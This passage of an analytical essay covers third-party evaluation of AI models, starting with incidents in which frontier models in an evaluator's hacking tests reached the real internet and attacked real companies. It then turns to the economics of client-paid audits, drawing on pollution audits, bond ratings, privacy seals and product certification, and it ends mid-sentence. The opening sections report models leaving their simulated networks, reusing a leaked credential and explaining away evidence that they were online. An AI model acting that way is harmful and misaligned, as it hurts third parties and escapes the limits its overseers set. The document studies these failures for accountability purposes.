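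The developers and their evaluator assigned the blame somewhat differently. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Meta said that Irregular had incorrectly allowed Meta's model to use the internet. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it would approach the repairs as if it were responsible. Some hacking tests need an internet connection because real attackers have one. Irregular now plans to document the settings of each exercise more clearly with its clients, which suggests that a firm with several clients and several kinds of test may need more careful paperwork than Irregular had.

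### One issue or several incidents

In its August postmortem, Irregular wrote that all the public disclosures referred to one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". It traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario. But Anthropic says each of the three incidents it disclosed in July took place in a different fictional scenario, and only one involved the company name that matched a real domain.

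The accounts agree if the "issue" is the open connection, but not if it is the scenario with the clashing name, which takes up most of Irregular's explanation. The name helps explain why several models attacked the same company, but Mythos 5 could publish harmful software without it. On Irregular's account, another client that never used that scenario would have little to worry about, but on Anthropic's, it would have to check every Irregular test that was supposed to be closed.

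The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* collected reactions from security experts. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. He also objected that the postmortem gave no dates, named nobody as responsible for the corrective measures, and gave outsiders no criteria for verifying them. The Record noted that Irregular had not given a total number of incidents. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, called the postmortem "full of excuses". Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec thought Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before offering to test anyone's models.

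Some of the criticism seems too harsh. Woodward saw a contradiction between Irregular's "single issue" and its later reference to many incidents at multiple organisations, but Irregular may have been referring to incidents outside its own tests. The Record wrote that Irregular had not said whether it had notified the third parties, but Irregular wrote in its postmortem that it had made sure they knew. Woodward had a stronger case about the clashing name. Irregular blamed a mistake in its review, said the domain was obscure, and warned that someone can register a matching domain after a test has been written. It never said whether its review had missed an existing domain or the domain had been registered later. Its plan to recheck names regularly would have prevented the problem only if the domain was new or a second check would have caught what the first had missed.

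The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a useful comparison because the test in which GPT-5.6 Sol strayed outside its simulated network took place in the same month. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and some of them acted against real people and services. The test began on 25 July. Security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. In its public report, the institute named the models, described each kind of incident and promised an independent review. It then stopped its highest-risk hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring the institute introduced before resuming most of its work around 1 October.

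Monitoring was therefore possible, although it may have been easier for the institute because it knew its models were online. In the institute's accident, an OpenAI model also reused an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public view, an odd example of something passing between clients.

Irregular promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely, and OpenAI said it would take part. The Record noted in August that the paper had no publication date. Irregular does not appear to have published it by early November, when Bloomberg wrote that Lahav had disclosed few technical details. He had published an 11,000-word essay in August, but it was about the future of AI security. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* had also found little detail about the repairs. Other evaluators can learn from the incidents to check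 their connections, but they cannot copy repairs that Irregular has not described.

### How far the warning travelled

Irregular passed a warning between competitors. Two days after hearing from Anthropic, it told OpenAI about the fault and about OpenAI's own case. By the end of July it had also told Meta and Google. Each developer could then check its records and contact the organisations its models had attacked.

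It is less clear how much difference the shared evaluator made. Anthropic published its findings, which named Irregular, only one day after Irregular spoke to OpenAI. Any of Irregular's clients could have read them and started looking. Irregular could, however, tell a client that the client's own models were involved, which might otherwise have taken a long search to discover. The first step in the sequence, from OpenAI's accident to Anthropic's review, depended on a public announcement rather than on any evaluator.

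People outside the group of clients had to wait to learn which companies were affected. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular whether the problem had affected anyone besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. On 7 August a spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and declined to go into detail. Irregular had already told Google by then, according to its later statements. Irregular wrote in its postmortem that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but it published the postmortem some weeks before Google's confirmation.

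A contract may have barred Irregular from naming Google, and a client might never hire an evaluator that exposed it without permission. Google said that it did not need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google notified the authorities. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google made sure the three organisations knew, so the people with the most direct interest did find out. But for about six weeks, the public knew of three affected developers while Irregular knew of four.

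The delay also made it harder to learn about the models. Irregular thought the incidents showed nothing notable about any particular model, because the target was poorly protected and most frontier models could have broken in. Anthropic at first took a similar view and called its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after closer study, it changed its mind and concluded that its models had been reckless in pursuing their task and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet.

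The four developers' models had by accident faced roughly the same situation, so comparing them could have been informative. Google reports that Gemini stopped all three times, which would compare well with Opus 4.7. But Anthropic's research model also stopped, and when Anthropic reran parts of that test, the model usually continued the attack. Gemini's results might also be partly luck, and someone would need transcripts from several developers to find out. Irregular wrote that evaluators and clients should agree on rules for sharing transcripts before an incident happens, which suggests that it had no adequate rules. METR has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents for at least eight weeks, with broad access to transcripts and staff, but the agreement gives it no right to see the other developers' records.

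A public reporting system would reach companies beyond one firm's clients. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test powerful AI. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask companies to share information about incidents and near-misses with the government, and to tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident. An open connection that no model had yet used might well qualify, so a company that followed the practices could have warned everyone before anything went wrong, provided it knew about the connection.

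### The risk of depending on one evaluator

Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) argues that what had looked like four developers losing control of their models was largely a problem with one supplier. This offers some reassurance about the models, though less after Anthropic's September findings, and none about how developers buy tests.

Suppose each evaluator independently has a 5% chance of making a serious mistake in a given year, and that the mistake affects all its clients. If four developers each use a different evaluator, the chance that at least one developer is affected in a given year is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. All four are affected in the same year only about once in 160,000 years. If they share an evaluator, the chance that any developer is affected falls to 5%, but all four are then affected together. The average number of affected developers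 is 0.2 a year in both cases.

Sharing therefore makes mistakes affect several developers at once, though not more often. This is worse if people rely on comparisons between developers or if all the developers need testing at the same time. After the discovery, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and Irregular paused the evaluations involved. An open connection also casts some doubt on the scores, because a model could have found help online or wasted hours on the wrong target. If every developer's score comes from the same flawed test, there is no unaffected result to compare them with.

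Using more evaluators also has drawbacks. Each would evaluate fewer models, and a new firm might make more mistakes than an experienced one. If dividing the work among four beginners doubled the chance of error to 10%, the average number of affected developers would double too. A developer could instead keep its main evaluator and pay a second one to repeat some of the most important tests in an environment it built itself. The second evaluator should not use the first one's software, because it may reproduce any fault in it.

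Clients can also check the evaluator. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking, and OpenAI announced a review of how it approves such tests. When several clients share a firm, one client's demands can improve the service for all of them. If Anthropic insists on a better-protected environment, Irregular has little reason to keep a worse one for Google.

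Investors did not seem to regard the incidents as fatal to the company. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported on 23 September, five days after Google's confirmation, that Irregular was seeking new funding. The fundraising doesn't show whether its clients were satisfied or merely had no alternative.

Even a careful client may learn too late that its tests were faulty. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for buyers of such services, points out that contracts usually define what a tester may attack but assume that the test environment works as both sides expect. It proposes letting clients ask months later whether their runs used a faulty configuration. To answer, the evaluator would need a record of which version ran, with what settings, who approved it and what has changed since. Such a record contains far less of the client's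 confidential material than a transcript, so the evaluator could keep it for years even if it had to delete everything else.

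## Whether payment by the audited company changes the report

An evaluator that hopes a developer will hire it again has a reason to write a lenient report. The problem predates AI. Accountants, bond-rating agencies and many environmental inspectors work under the client-pays model, in which the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings, so it is hard to say how much payment changes reports on frontier models. The best evidence comes from fields where researchers could compare a report with the truth, or with a report that somebody else paid for.

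### Why many clients might keep an auditor honest

One argument that client-paid auditors can still be honest goes back to two papers by the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo, including *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981). *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out her reasoning before criticising it. In her account, the first audit takes the most work because the auditor has to get to know the client, so later ones should be cheaper. Firms competing for a new client therefore offer to do the first year below cost, expecting to earn the money back later. The winner loses money if the client leaves early, which gives the client some power over the auditor.

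The firm's other clients give it a reason to report honestly. If it hides one client's problem and the truth comes out, the others may leave too, because nobody will believe its audits. DeAngelo called the profits a firm expects from all its clients a "collateral bond", because the firm forfeits them if it is caught cheating. A larger firm has more to lose, so it should be harder to corrupt.

A simple model shows how strong this protection could be. Suppose an auditor has n clients, each worth a profit of q, and discovers a serious failure at one of them. If it reports the failure, that client leaves and the auditor loses q. If it hides the failure, it loses nothing unless the truth comes out, which happens with probability p. In that case every client leaves and the auditor loses n × q. Hiding the failure therefore costs p × n × q on average, and honesty pays when

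p × n × q > q, which means p > 1/n

An auditor with four clients should be honest if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%, and one with a hundred clients should be honest if it thinks the chance is above 1%. The profit q cancels out, so raising every client's fee by the same proportion doesn't change these thresholds.

If some clients are more profitable than others, the client's share of the auditor's total profit replaces 1/n. An evaluator that earns 40% of its profit from one developer has a financial reason to be honest about that developer only if the chance of discovery is above 40%, even if it has fifty smaller clients. A specialist evaluator could easily depend this heavily on one developer, because there are so few frontier developers to work for.

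DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a problem and reports it. If an auditor finds 60% of problems and reports 90% of those, readers learn of 54% of all problems. The deposit gives the auditor a reason to report what it finds, but Simunic and Stein thought the link between its size and the chance of finding a problem was very vague. An auditor who would rather not know about a failure can choose easier tests, which is simpler to defend later than a cover-up.

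Simunic and Stein also objected that nobody had shown auditors' costs fall much as they get to know a client. The early tests they reviewed were inconclusive. In one, Nichols and Smith examined 51 listed companies that switched between the eight largest accounting firms and smaller ones from 1973 to 1979. Share prices tended to do better after a switch to a large firm and worse after a switch away from one, as expected if investors trusted large auditors more, but the differences could have been due to chance.

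### When clients prefer a lenient auditor

In the model, the other clients leave a dishonest auditor because they need one that outsiders trust. A company that only wants a clean report at a low price has less reason to leave. The table shows how likely discovery has to be for honesty to be more profitable than dishonesty, for different shares of clients leaving after a scandal.

| Number of clients | All leave | Half leave | A tenth leave |
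|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 50% | Honesty never pays |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 10% |

An honest report can also lose an auditor more than one client. Suppose an auditor with a hundred clients reports a serious failure at one of them, and that client and nine others leave for a more lenient auditor. Honesty now costs 10q instead of q, so even if every client would leave after a scandal, the chance of discovery has to be above 10% for honesty to be more profitable. Companies may also engage in auditor shopping, choosing or threatening to switch to whichever auditor they expect to give the most favourable report. If this is common, a reputation for leniency brings in business.

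Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had thousands of clients, and Enron supplied well under 1% of its revenue. According to the simple model, Andersen should have reported Enron's problems even if it thought the chance of discovery was only 1%. But the risk of losing everything was not enough to make Andersen act on the signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Andersen's clients left in large numbers, and the firm fell apart in 2002.

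One likely reason is that the firm as a whole doesn't decide what to report. A partner whose income and standing depend on one large client is like an auditor with a single client (n = 1), for whom honesty is never the more profitable choice in this model. Colleagues who would lose their own clients in a scandal may not hear about the problem in time. Andersen's leaders may also have expected a milder punishment. In June 2001 the firm paid a $7 million penalty over its audits of Waste Management, and most of its clients stayed. Enron's audit shows that having many clients doesn't guarantee honesty, but we can't infer from it how often having many clients helps, because nobody hears about the audits in which the threat of losing them kept the auditor honest.

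### The pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the strongest test of what happens when the client no longer hires the auditor. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an outside environmental auditor since 1996. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

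Under the rules, auditors needed qualified staff, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for an inaccurate report. But the regulator did little with the reports because it thought they were unreliable. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Plants that reported paying for one paid about 24,000 rupees on average, whereas a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

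The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees on average |
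| Re-checks | Almost none | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |

Engineering colleges that never audited these plants did the re-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reports with independent measurements in both groups.

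Audit reports under the old system were very inaccurate. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solids and droplets in smoke), but re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors' particulate readings also clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. The re-checks found more very clean plants as well as more dirty ones, which suggests that some auditors were inventing safe numbers without measuring. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

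The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. But its auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with only 14% in the re-checks.

The results don't seem to be due to better auditors choosing to work under the new system. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that those under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. This comparison uses only the auditors' reports. When the researchers included the re-checks, they had far fewer readings, and the improvement within firms was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

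About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants in the new system also polluted less. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system, a modest difference compared with how much readings typically vary. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. Limiting the influence of a few extremely dirty plants in the old system reduced the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

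The share of plants within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding the limit, but did so more than 70% of the time when pollution was over ten times the limit. So only the worst polluters had much to fear from an accurate report. AI developers might respond similarly if customers and regulators reacted only to extreme failures.

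### Which of the changes mattered

The trial changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid, whether anyone checked the work and whether the auditor earned a bonus for accuracy. The trial had too few plants to test each change separately, so the 80% reduction is the effect of all of them together. We can't infer from it what would happen if an AI company stopped paying its evaluator directly but changed nothing else.

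Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the changes depended on one another. If the plant still chose its auditor, paying the auditor from a central fund would not stop the plant from shopping for a lenient one. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. If no one checked the work, the auditor might keep a higher fee without doing more, or the plant might get some of it back. An auditor whose work was occasionally re-checked would still have a reason to be lenient if it needed plants to hire it.

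The evidence about the individual changes is weaker. When the bonuses began at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This was probably due to the bonuses, but the researchers had to assume that nothing else changed the two groups' reports at that moment. Auditors who had recently been re-checked at a plant under the old system also became more accurate there, perhaps because they realised that it could happen again.

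Both results are about checking and rewarding accuracy, so the trial provides less support for changing only who pays. The common fund that Koivula and Tlaie want for AI would still need a way to check the assessors' work. Checking might be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat. An engineer can usually sample the same chimney ten days later, but an AI developer may have changed its model by then. Two competent teams can also disagree about whether a strange answer counts as a failure.

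The new system cost about $1,300 more per plant, including what plants spent on cleaning up, and the researchers tentatively valued the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the figures rest on strong assumptions and that the results might weaken over time, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### When Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers

Bond ratings are a better test of the effect of payment alone. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower, or "issuer", is to repay it. Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) continued to charge investors until July 1974. For four years, the two largest agencies rated many of the same bonds while different people paid them.

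*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. An improving economy can't explain this, because it would have affected Moody's ratings of those bonds too.

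S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved its issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

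A higher rating may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that an agency paid by the issuer gets more confidential information. It finds that more favourable ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits later, and that these agencies became relatively better at predicting which borrowers would default. On this view, S&P had been too harsh when investors paid because it had less information.

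Both explanations could be partly right. An issuer that pays may share more information but share good news more readily than bad, making its rating both better informed and more flattering. Better information alone does not easily explain why the increases were concentrated among bonds with larger fees, unless those issuers also had more to disclose. The same difficulty arises with AI developers. An evaluator on good terms with a developer may see training records that no outsider would, which can improve the report even if the relationship makes the evaluator more sympathetic.

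Comparisons of current rating agencies don't favour either way of paying. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors. Of the three, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Agencies differ in much besides payment, so these results are weaker evidence of its effect than S&P's own change in who paid it. They do suggest that payment by investors isn't enough to make a bad agency good.

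*Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts that S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage-backed securities, which bundle home loans and had contributed to the financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies that help explain how ratings go wrong. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, and found that the ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, at one agency, the staff who monitored complex securities judged them more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated them. An AI evaluator could therefore keep the people who judge a model separate from those who sell the next contract.

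### Inspections of suppliers' factories

Big brands often send inspectors to their suppliers' factories to look for breaches of a code of conduct on working conditions. The brand pays for some inspections and the factory pays for others. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these inspections at almost 6,000 suppliers around the world and found that inspectors reported fewer violations when the factory paid.

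This is consistent with the Gujarat results but is weaker evidence. Nobody randomly assigned who would pay or re-inspected the factories to find out what the inspectors had missed. Factories that pay for their own inspections might have fewer violations to find. The evidence is broader, though, because the inspections took place in many countries and under ordinary commercial conditions.

Short and colleagues also found that inspectors reported fewer violations in factories they had visited before. The factories may have fixed the problems that the inspectors found the first time, or the inspectors may have become friendly with the managers or stopped looking as carefully. DeAngelo treats familiarity with a client mainly as a way of saving money, but if it also makes an auditor less attentive, some of the saving comes from a less careful audit, and readers get a less reliable report. An embedded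 evaluator who spends months with a developer's staff gains valuable knowledge but may also become less attentive.

### Bias without dishonesty

The psychologist Max Bazerman and several colleagues think much of the problem is unconscious bias, which an account misses if it assumes the auditor knows the truth and decides whether to report it. According to Duflo and colleagues, they argued in 1997 and 2002 that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. In 2006 Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Bazerman and a fourth author called the process "moral seduction". An auditor who gives a valued client the benefit of the doubt on one small matter finds the next concession easier, and may sincerely believe that every judgement was fair.

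If auditors' bias is unconscious, a firm full of honest people can still write reports that favour its clients. Threats are also less effective against this kind of bias, because people who think they are already being fair see no reason to change. The calculation that honesty is in the auditor's interest when p > 1/n assumes that the auditor recognises a choice between honesty and dishonesty.

Duflo and colleagues saw their trial as a test of whether close ties to clients would withstand a change in incentives. Auditors became much more accurate, so the ties did not withstand it. But inventing a pollution reading is usually deliberate, and auditors can stop when it no longer pays. The trial doesn't show whether bonuses would also correct an accountant's honest but generous estimate of what a doubtful debt is worth.

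Testing AI models involves many decisions of the second kind. An evaluator has to decide when to stop looking for a jailbreak, whether a model cheated or merely found an unusual solution, and whether "limited evidence of deception" is a fair summary of thirty strange transcripts. One such choice can more than halve a score, as with METR's estimate for GPT-5.4. A tester who wanted to please a developer could make these small decisions in its favour without writing anything false.

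The direction of the bias may depend on what the client wants. A developer that is proud of its model's abilities might welcome a high score, while one that wants to call the model harmless might prefer a low one. An evaluator can guard against bias in either direction by writing down the scoring rules before seeing any results, or by giving the transcripts to a reviewer who doesn't know which company made the model.

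### What fees, reputation and liability can do

Defenders of client-paid audits reply that good auditors are expensive and somebody has to pay them. Skill does seem to matter, since less experienced or less trained inspection teams reported fewer violations in the factory study. A well-paid evaluator, even one paid by the developer, may find and report faults that a badly funded one would miss.

Still, a client will pay for a thorough search only if it wants one. Most plants in Gujarat had no use for accurate measurements, so competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing it properly. Companies that buy security certificates can also choose a cheap and undemanding certifier. AI developers often have a better reason to pay, because they can use the results to fix their products. OpenAI, for example, would rather hear about a jailbreak from its own contractor than from a criminal.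 Payment is therefore less of a concern when evaluators are looking for faults, but a developer that wants to know about every fault may still not want its customers to read about them.

Reputation gives some auditors a reason to resist this pressure, even in a corrupt market. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), the Gujarat researchers measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had hired. Fifteen reported less pollution than the re-checks found, though the difference was statistically significant for only seven. The worst firm understated pollution by about 1.5 standard deviations, while the best showed no bias. The head of the regulator said that it knew which auditors were good and which were bad.

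The accurate firms seem to have survived by serving cleaner plants. These plants could hire a trusted auditor to show the regulator that they were likely to obey the rules, while dirtier plants bought cheaper, less accurate reports. Plants with an auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy had about 22% fewer costly penalties than plants with one at the 25th percentile. The same difference in accuracy was associated with 12% higher audit fees, but with so few firms this could easily be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that accurate auditors earned more from consulting for plants.

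This suggests that a careful AI developer might pay extra for a demanding evaluator to set itself apart from its rivals, as Brundage and colleagues hope. But in Gujarat the honest firms had only a niche, and the plants that most needed scrutiny went elsewhere. A voluntary market could produce excellent reports on the safest AI companies and leave the public no better informed about the rest. An auditor who earns more from consulting for a plant than from measuring its pollution has another reason to keep the client happy.

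Legal liability adds to what a dishonest auditor stands to lose. If a court or regulator would impose a penalty L on top of the lost business, honesty pays when

p > q / (n × q + L)

For an auditor with four clients, a penalty equal to sixteen clients' profits lowers the threshold from 25% to 5%. Liability could therefore help most when an evaluator has few clients, but it does nothing if the chance of discovery is close to zero. Gujarat's auditors could lose their licences for false reports, yet a large share of their readings were false. The rating agencies faced legal penalties and had reputations to protect, but their settlements came years after the inflated ratings had done their damage. Moody's employees told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that, after the company went public, it had encouraged them to focus on revenue and market share.

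The chance that someone discovers a false report will vary a good deal between AI tests. If an evaluator wrongly reports that a chatbot's safeguards are hard to break, uninvited researchers may disprove it within days of release. Outsiders may never be able to check if another evaluator wrongly reports that a model used only inside the company is unlikely to deceive its developers. Reputation and liability should restrain the first evaluator more than the second, even if both work for the same firm and charge the same fee.

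## What happened when companies chose their own security certifiers

A company that pays for a security test sometimes wants a rigorous one. Suppose a software company hires a firm to break into its systems and keeps the report private. If the testers get into the customer database, the company can close that route before a criminal finds it. If they find nothing, the company can't tell whether its systems are secure or the testers were lazy. It therefore has a good reason to hire skilled, thorough testers.

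Now suppose a hospital refuses to buy the company's software without a security certificate. The company may hire the same firm to examine the same systems for the same fee, but this time it is mainly paying for the certificate it needs to make the sale. Any flaw the testers report will delay that sale.

A little algebra shows how far apart the two purchases can be. Suppose an attacker has a chance h of exploiting a flaw that nobody repairs, the attack would do damage L, and the company would bear a share s of that damage. Repairing the flaw costs r, and a delayed certificate costs D. The company gains from a report that makes it repair the flaw only if

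s × h × L > r + D

Suppose a flaw creates a 10% chance of an attack that would do $1 million of damage, the company would bear 60% of that damage, and a repair costs $20,000. The company's expected loss is $60,000. A private test adds no delay cost, so the company gains $40,000 by learning of the flaw and repairing it. If the flaw also delays a certificate, at a cost of $100,000, the company ends up $60,000 worse off than if the testers had missed it. If customers would bear 90% of the damage, the company's expected loss is only $10,000, which doesn't justify the repair even when the test is private.

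Private tests aren't always harsh. A manager may commission one to reassure the board, or the sales department may send a summary to customers, and the report then serves as a certificate even if it isn't called one.

### Paid seals on websites

In the early 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified how they handled personal information. Sites paid up to $7,999 a year for the seal. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had endorsed private seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

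Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one. He used ratings of about half a million of the most popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites with software. The software entered a new email address in every web form and counted the messages that arrived. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware.

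| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In this sample, about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with about 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

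One holder of the seal, Direct Revenue, made advertising software that was known to install itself without consent and could disguise itself as a printer driver to avoid removal. Another, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts. A tester who gave it an email address received 485 messages a week from many different senders.

TRUSTe's members tended to run complicated sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test. But they still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. He attributes this to adverse selection, meaning that untrustworthy companies are the most eager to buy certification. A dubious site gains a lot by looking respectable, and a certifier that relies mostly on what applicants say about themselves will not keep it out. Edelman (2006) had already pointed out that certifiers are unlikely to be strict if they earn a fee for every certificate and nothing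 for a rejection.

TRUSTe rarely acted against members and had revoked two certificates in ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints from users and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet after complaints and found no problem. New York's attorney general later discovered that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, despite a privacy policy that ruled this out.

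TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusions of an earlier version of the study. It replied that 12% of applicants on average failed to earn a certificate, and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. These figures suggest it did some checking, but they don't measure how trustworthy the sites were afterwards. A better defence is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's privacy rules did not restrict, such as large volumes of email. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good business practice. He also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

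BBBOnLine's applicants also paid, up to $7,000 a year, so the fee alone can't explain TRUSTe's record. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members look better in the table, but there were so few that the difference may be luck. If they had been no better than other sites, about seven would have been expected to fail, and there would still have been about a 7% chance of three or fewer failing. In Edelman's regression for sites with downloads or forms, BBBOnLine's members come out slightly worse than other sites, but he describes that result as favourable, so the published minus sign may be a misprint.

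BBBOnLine, the stricter programme, had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applications, and it eventually closed to new applicants. Meanwhile TRUSTe grew from 28 certified sites in January 1998 to 1,554 in January 2006, and the untrustworthy share of its members rose from zero to 3.4%. The 3.4% figure is lower than the 5.4% in the table because it includes members outside the half million popular sites. Edelman had no ratings from the 1990s and had to assume that sites behaved then as they did later, so the trend is only approximate.

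Companies should stop paying for a worthless seal once users notice that it is worthless, but Edelman suggests that some users learn slowly. Respectable companies founded TRUSTe, and large sites such as Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal, so visitors had reason to recognise and trust it. Later members could exploit that reputation for years before it faded.

### Card terminals and a locked box of keys

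Website visitors can ignore a seal, but bank customers have less choice about the terminals where they type their PINs. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes how manufacturers got security approval for such equipment under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security.

The American standard that preceded Common Criteria used evaluators from the National Security Agency. Under Common Criteria, the manufacturer chooses and pays a commercial laboratory. Murdoch and colleagues point out that a manufacturer will want a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. To guard against this, a government body must license each laboratory, and that body grants the certificate itself after reading the laboratory's report.

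Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards complained that they lost business as a result. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because regulators may have corrected bad laboratories in milder ways, and any laboratory that loses a contract has an incentive to blame its own high standards.

Their main example is the Ingenico i3300, a terminal for shops. The standard required terminals to detect or defeat any device added to record PINs. The i3300 had a compartment at the back where a recording device would fit. A criminal needed only to cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a wire carrying unencrypted card details and PINs. Criminals were making similar attacks before the researchers published theirs.

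Sellers advertised the i3300 terminal as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The researchers could not find out which laboratory had evaluated it or get a copy of the report, though both should have been public. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the result. APACS, which represented British banks, ran its own scheme and called the terminals it approved "Common Criteria evaluated" rather than "certified", a difference few shopkeepers would have noticed.

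The i3300 therefore shows what can happen when a manufacturer chooses the laboratory and nobody supervises its work. The government body might also have missed the fault, although a laboratory that had to put its name to a public report would have had more to lose by missing it.

The IBM 4758, a device banks used to store cryptographic keys, passed a much more demanding evaluation, but its security still failed. Evaluators gave it the highest level under FIPS-140, a US government standard, after examining defences that included tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. They did not evaluate the banks' software running on the device, which decided when keys could leave it.

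The software was supposed to release a 112-bit key only if another 112-bit key encrypted it. A 112-bit key consists of two halves of 56 bits. If the halves are identical, the key is no stronger than a single 56-bit key, and an attacker can find it by trying every possibility. The attack worked like this:

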